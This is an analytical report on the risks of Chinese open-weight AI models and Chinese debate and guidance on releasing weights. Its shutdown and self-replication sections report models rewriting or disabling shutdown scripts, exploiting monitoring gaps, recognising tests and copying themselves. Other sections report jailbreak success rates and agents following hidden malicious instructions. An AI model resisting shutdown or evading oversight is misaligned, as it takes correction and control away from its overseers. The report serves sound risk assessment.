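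UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This makes the comparison of ability fairer, but the results are a poor guide to what the public can get from each model, because the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on. Even before Kimi K3 could be downloaded, its own safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attempting attacks, so refusals probably had little effect on its results. The assessment was still preliminary, because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot has since removed some cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3's successor.

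Estimates of how far Chinese models trail depend on the model and the test:

| Who measured | Chinese model | What they measured | Gap behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General capability | About 8 months |

The middle estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. *The Middle Kingdom Moves*, a newsletter article, reports the CAISI figure and adds that DeepSeek's own benchmarks had placed V4 roughly level with leading American models. The article also says that CAISI found V4 cheaper for its performance than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. In November 2025, CAISI had also found Kimi K2 Thinking, then the leading Chinese model, behind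 its American rivals.

A gap of a few months gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI found that this gap had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI does not predict whether open models will keep up with the large jump in closed models' hacking ability that it saw in April 2026.

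At advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone using V4-Pro could therefore make about 70 attempts for the price of one with the Anthropic models. The extra attempts would help with a step that the model completes occasionally, but not with one it can never complete.

### Biology and chemistry

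By late 2025, four models had outperformed human experts at finding errors in biology laboratory procedures, and two had outperformed them at planning experiments that copy genes, according to Concordia AI's first monitoring report. Safeguards were weak across the field. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

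The fullest recent assessment of a Chinese open-weight model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026. It compares the August version of V4 Pro with DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The August version exceeded human baselines on some biological tests and could help users troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It had extensive chemistry knowledge but was weaker in chemistry than the strongest models.

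V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas that Concordia AI tested, including hacking, manipulation and loss of control. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The main danger to the public from this version is therefore that it could help people who already have some skill. Tests of knowledge and troubleshooting leave out much of what building a weapon requires, such as obtaining materials and doing the physical work.

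### How well do refusals hold up?

In *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledges that open release creates a risk of misuse. The paper's safety section covers six public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own test questions, several languages and jailbreaks. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the "risk control system" that surrounds its official service. The figures without that system are the relevant ones for people who download the weights.

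When DeepSeek compared R1 with other companies' models, it could remove its own filters but not theirs, so the other models' scores reflect both their training and any filters their providers ran. R1 without its filters may look worse partly because its rivals' filters were still running. DeepSeek could have made the comparison fairer by testing other open-weight models on its own machines.

Outside researchers also found weaknesses in R1, but disagreed about where they were. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's language models were robust to direct harmful requests but vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that their safety differed considerably between Chinese and English. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 answered a substantial share of unsafe prompts. The two teams used different sets of prompts, which may explain much of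 the disagreement. Both found signs that R1 was less safe than V3, a DeepSeek model without R1's reasoning training. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on other companies' models.

CAISI tested a different weakness in September 2025. It found that agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents on American models to follow malicious instructions, such as commands hidden in material they were reading. These attacks harm the model's user, so a company that downloads a model for honest purposes is exposed to them.

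DeepSeek's newer models can still be jailbroken. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine attacked V4-Pro in May for the American research group FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). Low-skill attackers got past its built-in safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area tested, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked on V4-Pro without changes.

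Concordia AI found the August version of V4 Pro much safer than the April version under ordinary conditions, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, and made V4 Pro at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. A company that hosts the model can achieve similar results by adding good guardrails of its own.

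A model can score well on conversational safety tests and still have weaknesses elsewhere. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper introducing a rival family of open models, reports that Kimi K3 scored 0.975 out of 1 for safety in multi-turn conversations, slightly higher than the paper's own new model. Yet UK AISI and CAISI had seen Kimi K3 attempt cyberattacks without effective resistance. Conversational tests measure how a model answers questions and may not detect what it will do as an agent with tools.

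Results also vary widely among Chinese developers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores developers on public safety benchmarks, where a higher score is safer. Z.ai received 59.3, ahead of Google's 50.9 and far behind Anthropic's 73.5. Alibaba received 48.3 and DeepSeek 31.6. On these figures, a model's country of origin is a weak guide to how safely it behaves. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an outside evaluation found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 far behind leading American models on safety. The two findings are compatible, since Z.ai also trails Anthropic and OpenAI in the developer scores.

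### The shutdown test

The shutdown figures that ChinaTechNews reported come from the same assessment of V4 Pro. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI tested both conditions through an API and did not work directly with the downloaded weights.

Guardrails cut the behaviour by 70%, from 40% to 12%. Both conditions used the same underlying model, so the 12% figure describes a protected service, and the 40% figure is the better starting point for a downloaded copy run without protection. A hospital that installed similar guardrails around its own copy should still expect some failures, and would need a way to switch the machine off that the model cannot alter.

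The gap does not show that publishing the weights makes a model more inclined to resist, since DeepSeek's own copy would presumably behave the same way without guardrails. The test also does not measure the effect of fine-tuning, which could make the behaviour more or less common.

V4 Pro resisted shutdown in 40% of the test runs, but how often it would do so in ordinary use is unknown. Concordia AI urges caution about the results because it often saw signs that the model recognised this kind of test. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the situation as a puzzle and resist more readily.

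Concordia AI found that the models it tested had only limited ability to self-replicate, self-improve or act covertly over long periods. A model that edits a script but cannot do these things is more a reliability problem than an escape risk, because people can still cut the power. The risk would be much more serious if a more capable model both edited a script and had these abilities.

Another Chinese test had found similar behaviour a month earlier. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. It also exploited gaps in monitoring and followed deceptive instructions during long tasks. Reuters links the story to the safety company Fangcun AI. Two groups have seen a DeepSeek model interfere with shutdown, so the result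 is less likely to come from a quirk in one test.

### From copying files to self-replication

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI had crossed a red line by copying itself. Two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, succeeded in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. Critics objected that the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the tools and access they needed. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether a model could copy files and start a program. To escape in practice, a model would also have to find computing power elsewhere, get past security and avoid detection.

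Later researchers have made the test more demanding. Liu and colleagues added a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination and has limited resources. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides replication into smaller tasks, such as finding the model's files, moving them to another machine and running the copy there. It then combines the success rates into one estimate. If a model succeeded at each of five independent steps 80% of the time, it would complete all five only about a third of the time. The separate success rates also show which step the model fails most often.

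Publishing a model's weights makes one of these steps easier, because the model could download its files from public websites instead of stealing them from the developer's servers, as a closed model would have to. It would still need a powerful machine to run them on, and people could still notice the copy. The limited ability Concordia AI found in V4 Pro suggests these obstacles remain substantial, at least for that model.

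### Who tests the weights as an attacker would?

Few testers have combined all the steps that a skilled attacker could take. The main tests differ in what they removed or changed first:

| Test | Guardrails | Did testers retrain the model for harm? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on R1 | On and off | No |
| AISI on GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Occasional refusals, which testers overcame by trying again | No |
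| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Moonshot's safeguards, which did not stop the attacks | No |
| FAR.AI on V4-Pro | Built-in refusals, which testers attacked with jailbreaks | No |
| Concordia AI on V4 Pro | On and off, with jailbreaks | No |
| OpenAI on gpt-oss | None | Yes |

Only one test here deliberately retrained a model for dangerous skills, and that model was American. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not try to get the most out of them. Retraining may make only a modest difference for hacking, since the Chinese models refused so little to begin with. It may matter more for biology, where guardrails made the largest difference to V4 Pro and where retraining could add specialist knowledge as well as remove refusals.

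Test results are less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish a model if they arrive after its release. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's assessment, agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change or block the findings. These are good safeguards for independence, but the results came out about three months after the August version. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent had Fangcun AI and another safety company, Alice, test its Hy4 model before release. An outside test at that stage can still change the decision to publish.

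Such testing is recent among Chinese developers. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the highest grade in that category, a C+. The grades predate DeepSeek's commissioned assessment and Tencent's tests of Hy4.

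## How do Chinese scientists and think tanks weigh the risks of released weights?

Chinese experts who have spoken publicly about releasing weights mostly support openness. In 2026, however, several security scholars argued that developers should delay or restrict the release of the most dangerous models. Others would leave release unrestricted and control how people use the models afterwards. Nearly all of them are concerned with misuse, and they rarely connect released weights with loss of control. Several of China's best-known AI scientists do not appear to have taken a clear public position on release.

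### Who has taken a position

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory are among the Chinese scientists most closely associated with AI safety. None of them appears to have said publicly whether developers should withhold the weights of powerful models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, in which Yao is a leading figure, also appears not to have taken a public position. The association mainly represents China abroad, and Singer and colleagues suggest that one member, an industrial research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, may be there to represent the development side. The association therefore has little reason to take sides on a question that matters so much to Chinese companies.

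The fullest statements come from two events and a set of essays. In March 2024, a non-profit called The Intellectual held a panel in Beijing. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates it into English. In February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, discussed open models with Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, at an event during the Paris AI summit. In March 2026, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), six essays on how terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups might misuse AI.

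| Speaker | Date | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | March 2024 | Encourage open source and regulate misuse | Tsinghua professor and State Council adviser |
| Zhang Hongjiang | March 2024 | Support open source, but certify every model before release | Founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI; venture investor |
| Fu Ying | February 2025 | Openness helps people find flaws; closed models' opacity is more worrying | Tsinghua academic and former diplomat |
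| Xiao Qian | March 2026 | Decide by capability; release in stages or delay the weights | Deputy director of CISS |
| Sun Chenghao | March 2026 | Keep developers responsible after release | Researcher at CISS |
| Lu Chuanying | March 2026 | Agree international minimum standards for reviewing open models | Professor at Tongji University |
| Li Qiang | March 2026 | Restrict the deployment of high-risk models | Military law scholar |
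| Qi Haotian | March 2026 | Strengthen institutions before broadly limiting the spread of AI | Peking University scholar |

None of these people appears to have publicly reversed a position. The earlier statements are more favourable to release, possibly because models were weaker then. Another possible reason is that the 2026 authors are mostly security scholars writing about terrorism and crime. CISS has published both Fu's defence of openness and Xiao's case for staged release.

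The date matters particularly for Xue, who spoke in 2024, ten months before DeepSeek published R1 and more than two years before Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network. His remarks are good evidence of how he reasons but may not describe what he thinks of today's models. He now chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. He has continued to discuss AI risks, including in a July 2026 interview with the official newspaper People's Daily, which Pekingnology introduced to English readers.

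Most of these experts advise the government or work for institutions that do. CISS does research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. It also holds unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation group. The six essays followed talks with both organizations in Munich in February 2026, so their authors had reason to make proposals that Chinese and foreign governments could discuss together.

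The group also has commercial ties. Zhang's investment firm has backed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tsinghua, where Xue, Fu, Xiao and Sun work, co-hosted an AI summit in January 2026 with the open-weight developer Zhipu (Z.ai), according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The group has few technical specialists. Zhang is the only person in the table with a career in computing, and most of the others study law, policy or international relations.

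### Does openness make models easier to check?

According to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Fu said in Paris that open source carries risks but helps people find and fix a model's weaknesses in good time. She worried more about the complete opacity of some large companies' models. In that account, she attributes the view to Chinese academics and companies. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), written later that month, she presents it as her own understanding.

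Zhang had told the Beijing panel much the same a year earlier, saying that open models are easier to verify and review. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also argues in its December 2026 policy that open release speeds up academic research, encourages economic innovation and lets outsiders inspect how its models behave.

Bengio objected that bad actors could misuse open models, but he accepted that openness makes problems easier to identify. Both accounts of that concession come from Fu or her institute. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* describes a sharper exchange, in which Fu poked fun at Bengio's safety report in front of him.

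Fu and Bengio can both be right, because inspection helps much more with loss of control than with misuse. If a model tends to deceive its supervisors, it has that tendency on the developer's servers as well as in every downloaded copy, so everyone benefits if independent researchers discover it. Researchers who have the weights can study the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and the developer can then try to correct the next version.

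If researchers discover that a published model gives good advice on making weapons, people can still use it. People who want to make weapons may also learn from the discovery which model to download.

Researchers may not need public weights to inspect a model, even for loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro through an API and found that it rewrote shutdown scripts. A developer could also share its weights privately with selected researchers who need to examine the model's internals. But the developer would then choose the researchers, and might be slow to choose its critics. Public weights are more valuable to researchers who lack connections with the company, including many abroad.

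Open models can also help people defend their own systems. In *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* (Cheng, 2026), an interviewee named Liu says that commercial closed models often refuse cybersecurity requests out of caution, while open ones give developers more flexibility. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the most popular website for sharing open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

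Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Hugging Face also has far more AI expertise than most hospitals, so its success is weak evidence that open models will protect them.

Inspection is also more useful when a developer explains what it has tested and which risks it has accepted. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, although the company helped Concordia AI write a guide to managing the risks of open weights. Outsiders could test GLM-5.2 but could not check their results against Z.ai's judgement of what was safe to publish.

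### Releasing models up to a limit

Zhang supported open source, but he said in 2024 that any AI model released in future, open or closed, should pass a safety certification. He had heard that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes into safety, and he asked whether AI should devote 10% or 15%, since it too might lead to human extinction. Xue, Zhang and fellow panelist Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, had all attended a meeting in Beijing that month where Chinese and Western scientists drafted a statement on AI red lines. Some Chinese experts evidently support open source while also worrying about extreme risks.

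Xiao's essay contains the most detailed proposal for deciding what to release. She begins with the usual criticisms of open weights, including that dangerous abilities can spread before governments have rules for them. But she also criticises closed models because they concentrate power in a few companies and do not eliminate misuse. She concludes that the danger comes from certain abilities spreading quickly and without control, not from openness itself.

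She would therefore have developers ask which abilities they can publish and which need extra control. General reasoning and help with programming could be open. Developers should restrict the release of any model that tests show to have abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or an advanced ability to deceive. Put in order, her proposals would work roughly like this:

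1. Before publishing weights, the developer assesses how people might misuse the model. It tests what non-experts could do with it and invites outside specialists, for example in biosecurity, to take part.
2. The developer opens the model in stages, first for research, then to a limited group and finally more widely.
3. It delays the weights if safety research is not yet mature, and it can use licence terms to forbid high-risk uses.
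4. Once the weights are out, cloud companies and platforms monitor for dangerous use.

Staging the release is useful because the developer can still add filters, correct the model or withdraw it in the early stages, when a limited group uses it on the developer's servers. The licence terms are the weakest part, since criminals will ignore them. Sun points out in the same collection that mainstream open models already come with lists of forbidden uses and built-in guardrails, but that people can still fine-tune the models for other purposes.

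Developers release a model's weights as a whole, so they also cannot easily publish its programming skill without whatever hacking skill it has. Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers found that models with better general reasoning also attacked computer systems more successfully. The abilities that Xiao would allow may therefore come with dangerous ones, and filtering the training data, as Moonshot has partly done, may not fully separate them.

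Xiao's evidence also concerns AI models in general more than open weights. She cites a December 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, whose researchers questioned three models from 2024 about a route to producing a live virus and got relatively accurate technical guidance from all three. Only Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had published weights; the other two were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The result supports Xiao's claim that AI lowers the barrier to specialist knowledge, but it does not show how much publishing a model's weights adds to the risk.

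Limits based on capability also depend on accurate measurement. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), an American think tank, argues that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some judgements may be wrong, and an open model wrongly judged safe spreads around the world. Staged release partly addresses this, because a mistake may come to light while the developer can still act. A developer could also leave a margin for error by withholding models that score somewhat below the danger level. Neither precaution helps if the problem emerges only after the final stage.

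Xiao links releasing weights to losing control of AI most clearly through deception. Deception is a sensible criterion but unusually hard to test, because a model that deceives well may also hide that ability from its testers. Restricting the release would leave the tendency in the developer's own copy, but it would keep the model in fewer places, where someone responsible could still switch it off.

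### Who would enforce a limit?

A limit that only one company or country adopts may just send users elsewhere. In the last of the six essays, Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, warns that "safety arbitrage" (安全套利) easily weakens rules that only one or two countries adopt. AI models and computing power are widespread, and the groups that want to misuse them operate across borders.

In response, Lu proposes a treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. It would include minimum standards for the safety review of open models, regular assessments, and funding to help countries take part. The Montreal Protocol's success is encouraging, but it dealt with chemicals that a limited number of factories made and that were costly to replace in secret. Anyone can copy model weights in hours, so an AI treaty would have to require the review before publication.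 Xiao would start with something looser, a shared international understanding of which abilities need special care. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who leads Concordia AI, also discussed shared red lines as a path to cooperation.

Sun is more willing than the others to use trade controls. He would bring high-capability models into multilateral export-control arrangements and have cloud companies check the identity of customers who train large models. He cites as an example the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule from January 2025 that controlled exports of model weights. The rule is a poor precedent for open models because it exempted published weights and the United States dropped it within months.

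Sun also wants China to make its open-source companies, institutes and communities responsible for continuing to supervise the models they release. Developers cannot supervise every copy, because they can neither see nor repair private ones. They could, however, watch download sites for dangerous modified versions, warn known users about flaws and stop publishing further versions of a model that people are misusing.

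Li Qiang, who directs the military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, writes that the move to open-source language models has increased the risk of unauthorised access. He recommends safety red lines and limits on the deployment (部署) of high-risk models. If "deployment" means offering a model as a service, these limits would stop a company from running a dangerous chatbot but would leave the weights available for download.

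Li draws on a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. One of its researchers, Cheng Ying, proposed in 2024 that open models be exempt from liability. In 2026, CAICT expanded its AI safety benchmark to cover frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. Its tests could therefore inform decisions about release, but CAICT does not appear to have said what result should keep a model's weights private.

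### Governing use instead of release

Xue would focus mainly on preventing abuse. He told the panel in 2024 that someone who intends harm will find a way whether models are open or closed. He compared AI with biotechnology, which people can also misuse, and concluded that society needs a system to prevent and stop abuse by any organisation or individual. He also thought research should be open and companies should compete on closed products built from it, as happens in other sciences.

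Open-weight models no longer fit that division well. Shen (2026) reports that users have praised GLM-5.2 as the first Chinese open-weight model reliable enough for daily programming work. The same model can now be both a research object and a finished product, so a rule that research should be open is not enough to decide whether to publish it.

Xue is right that closing models would not end misuse, but it still matters how much doing harm costs. Sun argues that language models make attacks cheaper and defence more expensive, because governments need systems to detect and trace what terrorists produce. He also mentions models circulating on the dark web with their guardrails removed.

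Regulating misuse also depends on finding the people responsible. Lu explains that attackers may combine open models, commercial platforms, anonymous online communities and black markets, which makes it hard for investigators to establish who did what. Attackers who expect to remain anonymous have little fear of punishment and may take risks that a government would avoid, while the victims' countries bear the damage.

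Qi gives the most persuasive reply in favor of governing how models are used. He thinks AI-assisted biological design becomes highly dangerous only when combined with other failures, such as weak lab supervision, materials that people can obtain across borders, and practical know-how circulating online. Governments can act on each of these without restricting a model. Qi would prioritize stronger institutions, better coordination between regulators, and technical safeguards. He fears that broad limits on the spread of AI would hold back legitimate innovation and widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

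His reasoning applies better to weapons than to hacking. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and a laboratory, and a supplier or inspector may notice the attempt. A hacker who already has the weights needs only suitable computers and a network connection. If the hacker rents the computers, the cloud company may detect the attack. Otherwise, the last chance to stop the attack is usually at the target, such as a hospital with outdated software.

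Qi accepts some controls on models. He suggests that China and the United States could adopt basic safeguards at the same time, including guardrails on models that produce chemical or biological designs. His position is therefore closer to Xiao's than it appears from their conclusions. Both would treat biology as a special case, and the main difference is that Xiao would allow a developer to withhold the weights.

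Zheng reaches a similar view by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Governments keep nuclear weapons from terrorists largely by controlling scarce materials and making each country responsible for what happens on its territory. But AI models, computing power and data are commercial products that civilians use everywhere, so Zheng doubts that limits on quantities or materials could work. He wants countries to concentrate on preventing the most dangerous uses. His comparison is a good argument against trying to control every capable model, but it is less persuasive about the few strongest models, because only a few companies can train them and those companies alone control the weights until they publish them.

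State media have used a related argument to defend Chinese models against foreign criticism. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told businesses to consider the security of Chinese models. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes an unnamed Chinese expert who replied that security depends more on deployment, data isolation, access permissions and management than on a developer's nationality. The advice is sound for a company protecting its own records, but it doesn't address misuse, because attackers won't restrict their own access.

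The same precautions are more useful against loss of control. Denying an AI agent permission to change system files makes it much harder for the agent to rewrite its shutdown script, whether its weights are open or closed. A careful company can therefore run an open model reasonably safely. Publishing the weights adds the risk that less careful people will run the same model with broad permissions, and no regulator can inspect them all. Xue, Qi and Zheng argue for controlling use but do not address this problem.

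The neglect may be partly because some Chinese institutions consider loss of control a distant problem. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered this unlikely in the near term. According to AI Safety in China, which describes the report, the think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Putting misuse first was reasonable on that evidence, but the ranking came before TC260's Framework 3.0 cited cases of models disabling shutdown scripts, and before Concordia AI saw V4 Pro do so in a test.

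### What company leaders say

ByteDance's Li Hang gave the 2024 panel a commercial explanation for open source. He endorsed a view he had heard from Harry Shum, a computer scientist and former Microsoft executive, that a company's market position determines whether it publishes its models. On this view, the leader will not publish, nor will the second-placed company if it wants to compete for first place, but the third and fourth may do so to gain an advantage. When the moderator asked him to set business aside and consider safety, Li replied that companies such as Meta publish for commercial benefit, not for safety reasons.

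If Li is right, companies do not decide whether to release weights based on their safety arguments for openness. A company might stop releasing weights once it takes the lead, even if its models were harmless, or release a dangerous model to win users after falling behind.

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that frontier AI should be open to all. The Next Web notes that a published model cannot be recalled, but finds no clear evidence yet on whether open or closed models carry the greater risk. Zhipu has an obvious interest in the answer. Its Hong Kong share listing drew heavy demand from investors who expect Chinese AI to fill the gap left by restricted American models. Cheng reports that Zhipu's platform had more than 4 million registered users in March 2026, with customers in 218 countries and regions.

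Supporters of openness can also appeal to the public interest. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, CISS's August podcast *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) discussed how far open models are global public goods. They are in one respect, because one person's download doesn't reduce what is available to others. But criminals can download them too, so this argument doesn't address worries about misuse.

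Companies with closed models have commercial motives too. Anthropic once objected to open weights mainly because of intellectual property theft and now names safety as its chief concern, according to The Next Web, but either objection would favour its business.

DeepSeek gains users and attention from open release, so its behaviour is better evidence than its arguments. The company still argues for openness in its December 2026 policy, but it now requires separate approvals to host a model and to publish its weights. It has thus accepted that a model may be safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish.

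## When may weights be released under China's voluntary frontier-risk guidance?

The most detailed Chinese guidance on frontier risks is voluntary and comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Under it, a developer may publish a model's weights freely if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after someone retrains the model for harm. The developer should release a riskier model in stages and keep a model private if it crosses a red line. Chinese companies have also signed industry and international commitments to test their models, but these do not set a common level of danger at which a company must withhold the weights.

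### From test result to decision

The two organisations published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026, and its companion guide to open weights, by Tse and colleagues, came out that November.

All three documents use red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching a red line. The idea goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), whose title stands for safety improving in step with capability. The paper proposed only basic tests for models below the yellow line and more rigorous checks for models above it.

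In version 2.0 the method has six stages:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer considers misuse, accidents, loss of control and harm to society as a whole.
2. **Set the limits.** In version 1.0, one red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".
3. **Analyse the model.** The developer tests it throughout development to see whether it has crossed a yellow line. For biology, version 1.0 prescribes tests such as WMDP-Bio, which asks about hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks.
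4. **Evaluate the risk.** The results place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. **Reduce the risk.** The developer adds protections and repeats the evaluation until the risk is acceptable.
6. **Govern the process.** Risk committees and review boards make sure that staff follow it.

Under version 1.0, crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release. Version 2.0 tells the developer of a yellow-zone model to check customers' identities, restrict what goes into and comes out of the API, and oversee where people deploy the model. None of these measures works on downloaded weights, so Tse and colleagues adapted the zones:

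| Zone | General rule | Rule for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish in full, if likely modified versions are acceptable too |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and obtain authorisation | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or offer only an API while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone release |

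This table is the biggest change for open weights since version 1.0. The guide also keeps the red lines from version 2.0, including the one for loss of control, though it does not count loss of control among the risks that releasing weights makes worse.

If a published model is later found to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend action by others, such as identity checks and monitoring by download platforms. Platforms have limited power because people who re-upload altered models often drop the original usage restrictions.

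Tse and colleagues also help to explain the "prohibited conduct" that state television mentioned when TC260 published Framework 3.0. They say TC260 asks model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn people who download models, and specify prohibited uses. On this reading, TC260 wants developers and communities to write the prohibitions themselves. Tse and colleagues call the document version 2.0, but they cite the 2026 edition.

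### A lower limit for open models

Four factors determine how dangerous a release is: where people may deploy the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Shanghai AI Laboratory used the first three in its 2025 tests, and the guide adds the fourth.

The people who might cause harm range from ordinary users with a published jailbreak to groups with as much money, data and skill as the developer. A hosted service can turn some of them away, but all of them can get published weights, so an ability that is tolerable behind an API may be too dangerous to publish. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to measure what the best-equipped group could get out of the weights, rather than how the model behaves as released.

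The limit can change as resilience improves. A model that can find flaws in hospital software is less dangerous once hospitals have repaired those flaws, so weights that were unsafe to publish in March could be acceptable by September. But published weights reach every country at the same time, and Tse and colleagues do not explain which country's resilience should set the limit. Few strong models would pass if it were the least prepared country's, but if it were the developer's own, people elsewhere would bear a risk that nobody had assessed.

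The guide also has no numerical limits. It recommends a "holistic judgment" and accepts that different people will reach different conclusions about the same model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is stricter. It says developers should state the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and link each measurable warning sign to the protections it requires. Without such figures, two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to publish can choose the less restrictive one.

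### What to test before publishing

Under the guidance's testing advice, developers should estimate before training how much more dangerous the model would be with its safeguards removed. This added danger grows with model size, so it should influence how large a model the company builds.

Before release, the developer should attack its own model by fine-tuning it for harm, editing its weights and altering its internal workings. The safeguards also need to survive ordinary changes, such as compressing the model or merging it with another. Outside auditors need full access to the weights to check this. These requirements go well beyond common practice, since none of the main published tests of Chinese models involved retraining for harm.

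The developer then compares the model with what is already available. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that equals them needs standardised tests, and one "well below" them needs only simplified checks. Most leading Chinese models trail the best closed models by several months, so they are neither equal to them nor "well below" them. A company could reasonably claim that a model needs only the simplified checks even if it can already do serious damage.

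Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Good test results for a hosted service therefore do not justify publishing the model's weights later.

Keeping weights secure matters most during a staged release, because a theft would end the staging at once. Encryption could protect the weights by letting only authorised users run or alter a model. Tse and colleagues call the idea promising, but nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model.

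### GLM-5.3, from hacking test to download

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how the method might apply to cyberattack risk. Z.ai launched the model in August 2026, before the open-weight guide existed, so its zone has to be judged in retrospect.

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's score. Z.ai also worked with universities and security companies to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects using the model. More than 1,000 of these flaws were medium to high risk.

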